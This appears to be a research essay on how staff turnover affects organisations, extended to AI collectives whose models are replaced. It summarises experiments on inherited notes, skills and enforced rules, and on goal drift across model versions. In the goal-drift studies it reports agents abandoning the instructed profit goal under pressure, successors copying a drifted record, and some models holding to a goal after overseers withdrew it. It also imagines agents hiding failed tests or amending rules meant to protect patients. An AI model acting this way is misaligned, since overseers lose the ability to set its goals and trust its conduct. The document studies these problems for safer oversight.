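An annual turnover rate is the same whether twelve people leave in one week or one leaves each month. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* proposes that researchers also record how departures are spread over time, which positions they affect, and how capable the leavers, the remaining staff and the newcomers are. *All Turnover Is Not Created Equal* lists losing workers all at once among the more damaging patterns.

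Simón, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Collective turnover and unit performance*, studied resignations in 231 units of a clothing retailer in Spain over 36 months. Resignations that came close together hurt performance more than resignations spread over time. Resignations also did less harm where the remaining staff had a moderate amount of experience than where they had little or a great deal.

Part of the harm from clustered departures probably comes from understaffing rather than lost memory. According to an article from LSE, a workplace needs a minimum number of people at all times, and sudden departures can leave it below that number and overload everyone else. An AI collective avoids this problem because an operator who replaces a model fills every position immediately. The Spanish result therefore can't show how much a group suffers when it loses its experienced members but stays fully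 staffed.

### Shops that enforced their procedures

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed the US stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. More turnover did no measurable harm in stores where managers insisted on the chain's standard procedures, but the harm was pronounced where managers tolerated deviations.

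This is good evidence that an external store, such as a manual, can make up for the loss of members. If a shop assistant has always stocked shelves the way the manual prescribes, the next assistant can learn the method from the manual. But these shops all belonged to the same chain, and their managers differed in how strictly they applied its standards. The manual gave much less protection where nobody enforced it. Zubanov and Shakina's results also suggest that managers matter, since sales fell after managers left in both of the firms they studied.

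In an AI collective, software can do some of the enforcing. If the hospital's system blocks every release until someone has rehearsed a data recovery, new agents have to follow the rule from the start, whatever their dispositions. However, Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that repeats known tasks, which includes running the rehearsal but not judging whether an unusual change could lose a patient's booking.

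Procedures may protect an organization from the effects of turnover only up to a point, even when the work is routine. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) covers 30 divisions of a single agency. Where rules closely prescribed the tasks, performance improved as turnover rose from a low level, then declined as turnover rose further.

### The air traffic controllers' strike

Few organizations lose most of their experienced people at once. People have little reason to write about an office that replaced everyone and carried on as before, so the recorded cases probably overstate how much usually changes.

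On August 3, 1981, nearly 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike for better pay and shorter hours. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who refused, about 70 percent of the workforce. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had planned for a strike. It staffed control towers and radar centers with supervisors, military controllers, and controllers who had stayed or come back in time, and it cut the number of flights to what they could handle. Within about a week, airlines were flying roughly three quarters of their normal schedules.

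The FAA's central goal, keeping aircraft apart even if that meant delays, survived the dismissals because the written procedures for separating aircraft stayed in force, the remaining controllers knew how to apply them, and the agency's leaders chose to reduce traffic. New controllers studied at the FAA's academy and then trained on the job beside qualified colleagues. The FAA expected to rebuild its workforce in about two years, but even with complete written procedures, it took much longer to train enough controllers to handle full traffic.

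The strikers' aims also returned. The government had stripped their union of its right to represent controllers, but in 1987 a workforce made up largely of replacements voted to form a new union. Many of its complaints about staffing and working conditions were similar to the strikers'. Like the useful habits in the laboratory groups, these aims could arise again without a teacher, because the new controllers also had reasons to be dissatisfied with the job.

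### Fogbank and tacit knowledge

Thousands of experienced people remained during the strike, but the US government had almost none left when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 nuclear warhead. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The government had last made it in the 1980s and had kept few records of the process. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

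The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, recognized the danger in 2000. It planned to build a new facility early, practice in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But the new facility opened about a year late, which halved the time to relearn the process. NNSA stopped funding the pilot plant's work after 2003 and resumed funding in 2004. It put off the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches.

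The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million. Only $22 million of that went on fixing Fogbank production, while $23 million paid for the substitute and $24 million kept an assembly plant ready, so the total isn't a clean measure of what the lost knowledge cost. GAO blamed the delay and the extra cost on NNSA's failure to carry out its own plan, so better management might have made the same loss of knowledge much less expensive.

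The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had warned of this kind of loss in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapons designers, who described an unwritten judgment that newcomers acquired over years by working with experienced colleagues and testing designs. They argued that if everyone stopped designing weapons for a generation, documents alone wouldn't restore the skill, and nuclear weapons would to some extent have been "uninvented". They pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies' detailed descriptions of the American bomb, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it, yet both needed years to build their own. Both succeeded, though, so the loss of tacit knowledge may delay a successor without stopping it.

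Fogbank followed the same pattern. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said that retirements had made the work harder but that it had solved all the production problems. It called the new material at least as good as the original.

Nobody had ever known part of what NNSA had to rediscover, so it wasn't even tacit knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) explains that the original process depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The old supply of ingredients carried the impurity, but modern purification removed it. Overlap with the original workers would have helped with many things, but they couldn't have explained the need for the impurity because they hadn't realized it was essential.

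An AI collective could lose a habit in the same way. The hospital's old agents might have checked every release twice because of a quirk in the software around them, which an engineer later removed. If the agents had never noticed the quirk, they would not have mentioned it in their notes.

NNSA found that its first batches were wrong by testing them against known requirements. The hospital has no test that quick for its goal, because its new agents could release faulty updates for months before one of the updates lost a booking.

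### Replacing people to change an aim

Mass replacement has changed an organization's aims most clearly when someone wanted it to. The US Commission on Civil Rights investigates discrimination and advises the government, but has no power to enforce anything. For years it had supported affirmative action, including numerical targets for hiring minority workers. In October 1983, President Reagan dismissed three of its six members, all critics of his policies. After a dispute, Congress re-created the commission with eight seats, and new people filled five of them. In January 1984, the commission voted six to two to condemn a racial quota for promotions in Detroit's police force.

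The commission had kept its name and basic legal duties. Both sides could say they were defending equal treatment under the law, but the new majority understood equal treatment differently. Two of the dismissed members had regained seats and cast the two dissenting votes, which put the change on record but couldn't prevent it. The case is weak evidence about accidental drift, since the people who made the appointments knew the candidates' views.

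The country of Georgia replaced its traffic police far more completely. Officers had routinely stopped drivers to extract bribes and passed part of the money to their superiors. The World Bank's *Fighting Corruption in Public Services* (2012) describes how a new government dismissed the entire force of about 16,000 in 2004, leaving the country without traffic police for a while. The government then set up a smaller patrol force, made up mostly of people who had never been police officers, and paid its officers far better. It also sent undercover officers to check on them and punished those who took bribes, and bribery on the roads became rare.

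Enforcing traffic law had always been the official goal, but the old officers had actually pursued a different one, which was carried by their shared habits and disappeared with them. Levitt and March observed that most police recruits come to act as their colleagues do, which suggests why the government avoided overlap. If it had replaced the officers a few at a time, those who remained would have taught each newcomer to collect bribes. Replacing the officers can't explain the whole improvement, though, because pay, supervision and punishment changed at the same time. New recruits on the old salaries might well have started asking for bribes without anyone to teach them.

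An operator might replace a whole AI collective at once for a similar reason, if the old agents had picked up a bad habit such as hiding failed tests. But the Georgian government could leave the old officers' habits behind because those officers had written few of them down. An AI collective's habits may be recorded in its message archive, where the new agents would read them when they start.

People can also replace nearly every member of a large organization without overlap, as Georgia did with its police, so the difference between human organizations and AI collectives is partly one of degree. Georgia did this once, during a political upheaval, and took months to put a new force on the roads. The operator of an AI collective can replace every member overnight as routine maintenance, and may do so again when the next model appears.

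## Experiments on giving new agents the old agents' notes and rules

After a wholesale replacement, new agents learn mainly from what the old ones stored. In 2026, several research teams measured how useful this stored material is to agents that didn't write it.

The most controlled of these experiments is in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* Ankit Goyal and Jaideep Ray scripted 48 artificial work histories and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so no model could have learned them in training. They use "writer" for the model that turns a history into a store and "reader" for the model that later answers questions from that store.

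They compared four ways of storing a history. One keeps the full transcript. Another splits the transcript into passages and uses search to fetch the eight that best match each question. In the third, the writer summarizes the history in free notes, up to a size limit. In the fourth, a fixed schema, the writer fills in fields that the designers chose in advance, such as each project's deadline. The choice of writer matters only for the notes and the schema, since the other two formats keep the original text.

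### The same notes with a different reader

For a switch from model A to model B, Goyal and Ray measure the share of performance that B retains when it has to use A's store:

*R* = (*a*_inherited − *c*) / (*a*_own − *c*),

where *a*_inherited is B's accuracy with A's store, *a*_own is its accuracy with a store it wrote itself, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, which is practically zero here. The two models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both with fewer than 10 billion weights. Qwen answered 47.19 percent of the questions correctly from its own notes and 33.91 percent from Llama's, so *R* is 0.3391/0.4719, or about 0.72. In the other direction *R* is 1.26, because Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own.

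Qwen did 13.28 percentage points worse with inherited notes, and Llama did 9.91 points better. Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether switching models does harm on average across both directions. It didn't, because the loss and the gain nearly canceled out. An operator who looked only at that average would conclude that notes are safe to pass on.

The table shows the accuracy of each combination, in percent.

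| Reader | Llama's notes | Qwen's notes | Forms filled in by Llama | Forms filled in by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6 | 47.5 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| Qwen | 33.9 | 47.2 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

With free notes, accuracy depended mostly on the model that wrote them. Replacing Llama with Qwen and keeping the old notes would lower accuracy from 37.6 to 33.9 percent, even though Qwen does much better with its own notes. With forms, accuracy depended on the model reading them, and it made almost no difference which model had filled them in.

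Goyal and Ray designed the forms' fields to match the kinds of events in their histories, and the reader looked up individual entries instead of reading a long text. A real collective might lack these advantages. Forms are also limited to what their designer anticipated. The hospital's form could have a field for the date of the last recovery rehearsal, but it probably wouldn't have one for why the old agents distrusted a certain kind of database change.

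### What summaries leave out

To find out where the notes went wrong, Goyal and Ray first handed the reader the exact notes that bore on a question, and then the original event. If *a* is the normal accuracy, *a*ₛ the accuracy with the right notes and *a*ₑ the accuracy with the original event, the distance from a perfect score splits into three parts:

1 − *a* = (*a*ₛ − *a*) + (*a*ₑ − *a*ₛ) + (1 − *a*ₑ).

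The first part is the accuracy lost because the reader failed to find the right notes, the second is the accuracy lost when the writer wrote them, and the third is the accuracy lost to the reader's remaining mistakes. For free notes the parts were 0.036, 0.467 and 0.081, so about 80 percent of the shortfall arose when the notes were written. The shortfall is measured from perfect accuracy and was large even for models reading their own notes, so the 80 percent is not a share of the harm done by switching models.

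The main problem with Llama's notes was missing content rather than unfamiliar wording. When Qwen rewrote them in its own style, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept only 64.5 percent, even though they were longer.

To repair that kind of loss, the new model needs the original history as well as the old notes, and it must be able to work through that history. Goyal and Ray set a target of 90 percent of the accuracy that the new model would reach with fresh notes of its own. Rewriting the old notes alone missed the target for all 48 histories, in either direction. When also given the original history, Qwen reached the target in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of 76 cents. Llama never reached it, because every attempt hit the limit on how much it could write.

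*MIGRO* (2026), which describes a memory system that keeps exact records, explains why even a much better model couldn't repair such notes. If two different histories would produce the same notes, a reader with only the notes can't tell which one took place, so it can't reliably answer a question whose answer depends on which it was. For example, if a project's budget rose from 17 to 18 and then to 19, the first figure can't be recovered from notes that keep only the latest. Sunehag's calculations are consistent with this, since an adapter that needs few resources works only while the old record stays readable.

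In tests of *MIGRO*, researchers built a memory with a Qwen model and passed it to other models. A Mistral model scored 45.48 with the inherited memory and 45.19 with one it built itself from the full history. A Phi model scored 49.73 and 49.65, respectively. The system stored a history of a million tokens in about 1.9 megabytes, not counting the software that all users share, so saving space is a weak reason to delete old records.

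The hospital has better reasons to limit access to its message archive. The archive may contain private information about patients. Choi and colleagues also found that new models pick up more of an old model's habits from transcripts than from summaries. The hospital could restrict access to the archive and give its new agents summaries, then return to the archive if the summaries prove inadequate.

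Goyal and Ray also found a case where gradual replacement is worse than replacing everything at once. Many search systems use a separate model to turn each stored passage into a list of numbers, and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Upgrading this model for every passage raised accuracy from 42.6 to 54.5 percent. Upgrading it for only half the passages raised accuracy to 47.5 percent, because the old and new numbers were not comparable. The software gave no warning, since both lists had the same length. An operator may have good reasons to replace agents one at a time, but should rebuild the index they search all at once.

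### Rules to read and rules that software enforces

A new agent may be given a rule and still not follow it. Du and colleagues tested how much it helps to have software apply the rule as well. In their system, RELIC, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to the way two programs connect. If enough other agents approve, the system stores the rule in a structured form that specifies when it applies, which role is responsible, what evidence that role must provide and what happens if it doesn't.

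The software then uses the rule in two ways. First, the rule affects what agents do next. In RELIC, a scoring formula usually chooses an agent's next action, and the language model only writes the code or messages that action needs. The formula scores each possible action on 32 features, including the progress it would bring, how well it fits the agent's role and whether any rule applies. Apart from a small random adjustment, the software then samples an action from these scores as language models sample tokens, at a temperature of 0.6.

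Suppose an agent can either review a change or merge it into the shared code, and both actions have the same score, so each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If a rule takes 0.4 off the score for merging without a review, the chance of merging falls to 34 percent.

The software can also refuse an action that breaks a rule. In one project, the agents adopted a review rule at step 21 of 336, and the software enforced it 211 times on 12 proposed changes. Eleven of the 12 later went into the shared code.

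To test whether such rules help newcomers, Du and colleagues gave new teams new software projects but no code, messages or memories from the earlier work. Teams with no inherited rules passed 25.4 percent of the tests of their software. Teams given the old rules as text passed 34.6 percent, and teams given the same text with enforcement passed 41.2 percent. The text alone therefore produced more than half of the total gain. The extra gain from enforcement is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 points.

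The new members in all three groups ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the experiment tested instance turnover. Du and colleagues leave transfer between models to future work. Enforcement might matter more after a model replacement, because a software check works the same way however the new model interprets the text, or it might matter less if the new model follows written rules better.

Enforcement helped even without turnover. In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, teams developed their own rules as they worked. They fully met 22.2 percent of their projects' requirements when software enforced the rules, and 15.0 percent when the rules were just text. Because the agents had proposed and approved the rules themselves, failing to apply a rule when it mattered is a likelier explanation for the difference than not knowing the rule.

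Software can also show an agent a relevant rule just before it acts, without forcing it to obey. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, tested this with simulated customers of an online shop. Their agents had a library of skills, written instructions for particular kinds of task. Whenever an agent drafted an action that would change an order, the software held the action back, showed the agent the matching skill and let it draft the action again. With this step, the agents completed 83.6 percent of the tasks.

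When the software instead kept the skills in the agents' context throughout and let the agents decide when to use them, they completed only 65.6 percent, compared with 82.0 percent for agents given no skills. In this test, agents benefited little from seeing each skill at the right moment, and constant exposure to all the skills did considerable harm. This is a reason for the hospital to be wary of pasting its whole rule book into every new agent's instructions.

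A stored skill can also have no effect because it never reaches the agents. Yu and colleagues revised one skill library over several rounds, and a faulty trigger in the last version kept the software from supplying any skills in the 86 test tasks. An overseer who opened the files would still have found the skills there.

### Passing skills and rules to a different model

Other experiments also changed the reader. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) had models develop skills by practicing on sets of tasks, then gave the skills to other models. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) swapped stores of rules between two models that handled bank customers' requests. The first three rows of the table come from *WikiSkill* and the last two from *Learning on the Job*. All scores are percentages of tasks done correctly.

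| Writer | Reader | Task | No store | Writer's store | Reader's own store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-4-31B | Mathematics | 33.9 | 73.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Spreadsheets | 50.5 | 18.1 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Spreadsheets | 50.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large | Banking | 6.4 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 | Banking | 24.8 | 31.4 | 49.5 |

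For banking, the last column gives the fourth and final attempt at each task, when the reader's own store was fullest.

Skills written by a weaker model can clearly help a stronger one. Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest model that Tang and colleagues tested, wrote mathematics skills that more than doubled the score of a model nearly eight times its size. It could also write instructions that it couldn't follow itself. The skills it wrote for searching long documents slightly lowered its own score, from 30.2 to 28.5 percent, but raised the larger Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 42.1 to 52.9 percent.

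Its spreadsheet skills, however, badly hurt Gemini's performance. They included workarounds that kept the small model from making errors, such as writing commands on a single line. Gemini followed these when it might otherwise have written a complete program. The skills also required so many separate checks that Gemini sometimes ran out of permitted steps before it finished. The resets that Anthropic's engineers added for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were a similar workaround. The hospital's notes may contain others, and a new agent can't easily tell which instructions protect patients and which only compensated for the old model's weaknesses.

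In the banking experiment, each model benefited from the other's store of rules. After each failed conversation, the writer received the correct sequence of actions and recorded one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", copying the important values exactly. These rules are closer to Goyal and Ray's forms than to free notes, which may be why they transferred well. On tasks that the writer had solved but the reader never solved alone, the reader succeeded in about 31 percent of attempts when given the writer's rules, whichever model was the reader. Claude's figure is very uncertain because it had only seven such tasks, compared with 49 for Mistral.

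These gains probably overstate what a new model would learn from an ordinary archive. The writer was given the correct answers and built its store on the same 97 tasks that the reader then attempted. The experiment therefore shows that a new model can use a recorded solution when a similar case recurs, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar cases. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. They cite a study of another system, MemCollab, in which giving one model's memory to another could make the second perform worse than it did with no memory.

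How much a store helps a new model is hard to predict from how good the model is. Yu and colleagues developed a library of skills on a mid-sized model and gave it unchanged to several stronger ones. On the shop tasks, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored almost the same without the library, 72.4 and 73.5 percent. With it, Claude's score rose by 15.6 points and Gemini's by 4.8, though the smaller gain could be chance. On airline bookings, the effect on three models ranged from a gain of 7.0 points to a loss of 1.5. These comparisons also include the software that tracks each task and supplies the skills, so the effects can't be attributed to the written skills alone.

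An operator can improve a store by testing it on the new model and fixing what goes wrong. In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote skills for 206 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 55 of the tasks without the skills and 47 with them. GPT-5.5 then revised the skills up to three times based on Claude's failures, and Claude solved 100 of the tasks with the revised skills.

The researchers also gave Claude and three other models the skills that GPT-5.5 had revised in response to its own failures. All four did better than with no skills, but worse than with skills revised in response to their own failures. GPT-5.5 wrote both versions, so the difference came from whose mistakes had guided the revisions. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers revised and scored the skills on the same tasks and kept the best version. But more attempts alone don't explain the gains. On 86 of the tasks,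 GPT-5.5 solved 53 with the full method but only 33 when it rewrote the skills freely after each failure.

The hospital could do this during the notice period before its old model is retired, by running the new model on past cases and correcting the notes wherever it makes a mistake. A short test would catch a collapse like Gemini's on spreadsheets, but not a loss of three or four points. When Goyal and Ray used 20 of their 160 questions to predict a model's score on the other 140, the average error was about ten points.

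### Messages that only one model can read

All these stores are text, which any language model can read. Some designers instead let agents send each other their models' internal numerical values. This saves the time needed to write and reread messages but requires a trained converter between the sender and the receiver.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatBridge*, replaced the sender in such a system and left the old converter in place. The receiver had to solve mathematics problems that it knew only through the sender's messages. It solved 12.00 percent with the original sender, 0.50 percent with no messages and 0.67 percent after the replacement. The share of the benefit that survived was

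(0.67 − 0.50) / (12.00 − 0.50) ≈ 1.5 percent.

With a different receiver it was 10 percent. On a set of household tasks, none of the benefit survived with either receiver.

Zhu and colleagues propose sending all messages through a third model, the Bridge, which stays the same when agents change. Each agent's model then needs one converter to the Bridge and one from it. Ten models would need 20 converters with the Bridge, instead of the 90 needed to exchange messages directly, one for each direction between each pair. When the operator replaces a model, only that model's converters need training.

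With the right converters, small models solved an average of 14.8 percent of the mathematics problems, so some of the content reaches the receiver. A faster version scored 18.0 percent, but it builds the receiver's input from the task prompt, not from the sender's internal values. Its scores were identical whichever model was the sender, so they don't show that messages still work after a model is replaced.

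If the hospital's agents had communicated this way, the new model couldn't have used their message archive without suitable converters, and the hospital's staff could never have read it. A Bridge only postpones the problem, because replacing it may require retraining the converters on both sides.

### From procedures to goals

The experiments show that a store's value depends on who wrote it, who reads it and whether software enforces it. But they measured facts and procedures, for which the researchers had correct answers or working tests. Goals also involve priorities, so the hospital's new agents could answer every question about the booking rule correctly and still release an update early because they gave more weight to the deadline. Old records could also mislead a successor about the goal itself, which experiments on goals and conventions examine more directly.

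Enforcement seems the most promising way to preserve a goal when the model is replaced, but it works only for what software can check, such as whether the hospital's recovery rehearsal took place. In RELIC, 87 percent of the rules that stayed in use concerned reviewing and merging code, preparing releases or providing evidence.

Enforced rules also give little protection if agents can easily change them. RELIC's agents can amend their rules, and an amendment needs at least two supporters and two approvers. Twenty copies that shared an objection to a rule could easily meet that requirement, so the hospital should let only its own staff change the rules that protect bookings. Du and colleagues turned off amendments for the newcomers in their transfer test, so the results don't show whether the newcomers would have kept the rules they inherited.

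## Experiments on whether goals and conventions pass to a new model

No published experiment appears to have replaced the model behind a whole AI collective and then tracked the group's goals. Researchers have studied parts of the problem by comparing how successive versions of a model judge the same cases, having one model take over a job that another was doing badly, and simulating groups whose members maintain a shared opinion by following one another.

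### How far successive versions agree

The strictness of the hospital agents' model partly determines whether they hold back a doubtful release, and it can change sharply between versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked twenty models to review the same 24 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Every model received the same prompt and rated each paper from 1 to 4. The table shows how often each model gave a 3 or 4, the ratings that favor acceptance.

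| Reviewer | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen | 8% each |
| OpenAI's eight models | 0 to 29% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Anthropic released the five Opus versions between February and September 2026. Chance explains very little of the difference between the first and the last. Fifteen of 22 papers fell below the line and none rose above it, whereas rerunning either version moved only one paper across the line.

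The two versions still largely agreed on which papers were better. On 57 further papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. If a hospital switched from one version to the other, the new agents would probably rank releases by risk in much the same order, but they would use a different cutoff.

Stating the cutoff in the instructions didn't fix this. When Guo told the models to give roughly the top 30 percent of papers a 3 or 4, the share receiving those scores stayed at 12 percent with Opus 5.5 and rose to 92 percent with Opus 4.6. Each review covered a single paper, so a model had to guess how that paper compared with the others. The hospital's agents would face the same difficulty if they were told to hold back the riskiest tenth of releases.

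A model's strictness also shows in what it writes. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had models rate the papers from the remaining criticism. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticism with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of favorable ratings by 35 percentage points, even when an OpenAI model did the rating. The gap was still 24 points after the criticism was rewritten to remove evaluative wording, partly because Opus 5.5 listed far more weaknesses. New agents that read an old model's reviews may therefore inherit some of its strictness along with its facts.

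Other habits change over a longer series of versions. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, with and without a "right?" that invited agreement. Adding "right?" made the early GPT and Claude models 4 and 7 percentage points more likely to agree, respectively, but made the latest ones 28 and 32 points less likely. If the hospital's agents confirm decisions by asking each other such questions, an upgrade could change the answers even when the facts stay the same.

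Parikh also found traits that a developer's models seem to share. When users put pressure on them, Anthropic's models tended to acknowledge the user's feelings and offer an alternative, while Google's more often cited their own nature or rules. Other evidence is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found recognizably similar reasoning in versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's models, but each OpenAI model was closer to another developer's models than to the rest of OpenAI's. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found stable differences between individual models that their developers did not fully explain. Staying with one developer is therefore weak protection for a group's priorities.

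Models also differ in the values they write down for themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), researchers had models revise their own prompts and classified the values in the revised versions. Acknowledging uncertainty appeared in most of GPT-5.1's nine runs but in only one of GPT-4o's. In a collective whose agents may edit their own standing instructions, the stated values could change after a model replacement, even if the new agents inherited the old text.

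An operator may not know that a model has been replaced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) traces this concern to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. They found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

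*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that on six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff date than usual and its comments changed. A different model was apparently answering under the same name. The scores for presidential actions hardly changed, so an operator who watched only the scores would have missed the change.

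Operators can look for such changes by testing behavior regularly. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) started with 318 features of how agents work and found 79 that were stable for a given model across tasks and also distinguished one model from another. The hospital could measure features like these before and after a switch, but it would need separate tests for a group's particular goal.

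Developers could also try to pass on a disposition through training. The subliminal learning experiments trained a single student on a teacher's outputs, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) repeated this step for ten generations. The trait appeared in 56 percent of responses in the first generation and 21 percent in the tenth, while the untrained model never showed it in 300 responses. A measure of the models' internal activity faded less and was still about half the original teacher's level in the tenth generation. Later generations may therefore keep more of an inherited disposition than their behavior shows.

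### When the record contradicts the instructions

A new model often inherits both a statement of the goal and a record of how its predecessor behaved. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested what happens when the two conflict. Their agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to favor the environment instead. In this simulation no stock served both aims. Menon and colleagues measured drift from the instructed goal at each step as

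*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*B*ₛ − *B*ₘ)/*B*,

where *B*ₛ is the money in stocks that serve the instructed goal, *B*ₘ the money in stocks that work against it, and *B* the total budget. If the fund is fully invested, drift is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks.

During a 30-step run, GPT-4o-mini strayed from the goal of maximizing profit. Newer models that did the job from the start under the same pressure showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's record and had them continue for ten more steps, with the instruction to maximize profit still in place.

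Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally followed the record and moved even more money into the wrong stocks. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually recognized the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal.

The same external store can contain instructions that preserve a goal and a history that undermines it. A human recruit faces a similar conflict when the handbook forbids bribes and every colleague takes them. Georgia's government removed those colleagues, but an operator who replaces every agent and keeps the full archive still lets the new agents see how the old ones behaved. Menon and colleagues passed on the complete record. A summary might have carried less of the drift, since Choi and colleagues found that summaries pass on fewer habits than transcripts,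 but it could also have described the drift as normal practice.

In another test, the agent had instructions to minimize emissions until it passed a threshold and then to maximize profit. GPT-4o-mini did the first phase and ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, GPT-5.1 was the only successor that consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. Most of the others correctly identified which goal applied and put new money into profitable stocks, but they did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited.

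If a fund has $100 in the wrong stocks and its new manager puts the next $100 into the right ones, drift falls from 1 to 0.5 and stays there until someone sells. Similarly, the hospital's new agents could examine every new update carefully but never revisit the risky ones their predecessors released.

An earlier version of the prompt did not say explicitly that the goal covered the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held. When this was added, GPT-5-mini recovered fully, but the other models changed little. Models that were better at following the operator's instructions over a user's contradictory message were not reliably better at resisting an inherited record. Qwen3-235B did relatively well on that test and still followed GPT-4o-mini's example.

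An old record can also preserve a goal that the overseers have withdrawn. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the instructions to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although Claude's reasoning version usually switched. No model was replaced in this test, so each one was following its own record.

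The second setting was a hospital emergency room, where the agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to rank by medical need instead. Drift was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the number of possible wrong pairs. Nearly all the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably. Menon and colleagues think this was mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models' own preferences may also have mattered.

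These tests used a single agent and models from 2024 and 2025, and the main takeover test used only one of GPT-4o-mini's runs. They show that a goal may not carry over even when the instruction is intact, but they don't measure how often a current model would follow a bad record in real work.

### Opinions that members keep alive in one another

A group can hold on to an opinion even if its members remember nothing. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents that ran on the same model and each supported one of two opinions. At each step, the software picked one agent, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and did not see their own last answer.

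Let *m* be the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose A almost always fitted the formula

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own bias, which is positive if it leans toward A.

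When *β* is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, the group can settle on either opinion and stay there. The bias is weak enough if

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. In that range, the group's opinion depends on its history as well as its members, an effect that physicists call hysteresis. De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated it by adding 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50. The group swung to the stubborn agents' side of a question about gender and stayed there after they had gone. On a question about energy, where the model's bias was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

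More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.1 8B returned to its own preference on the gender question regardless of the group's starting opinion. Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely. Models from the same family usually had more similar biases than models from different developers, which suggests that a closely related successor is less likely to overturn an inherited opinion.

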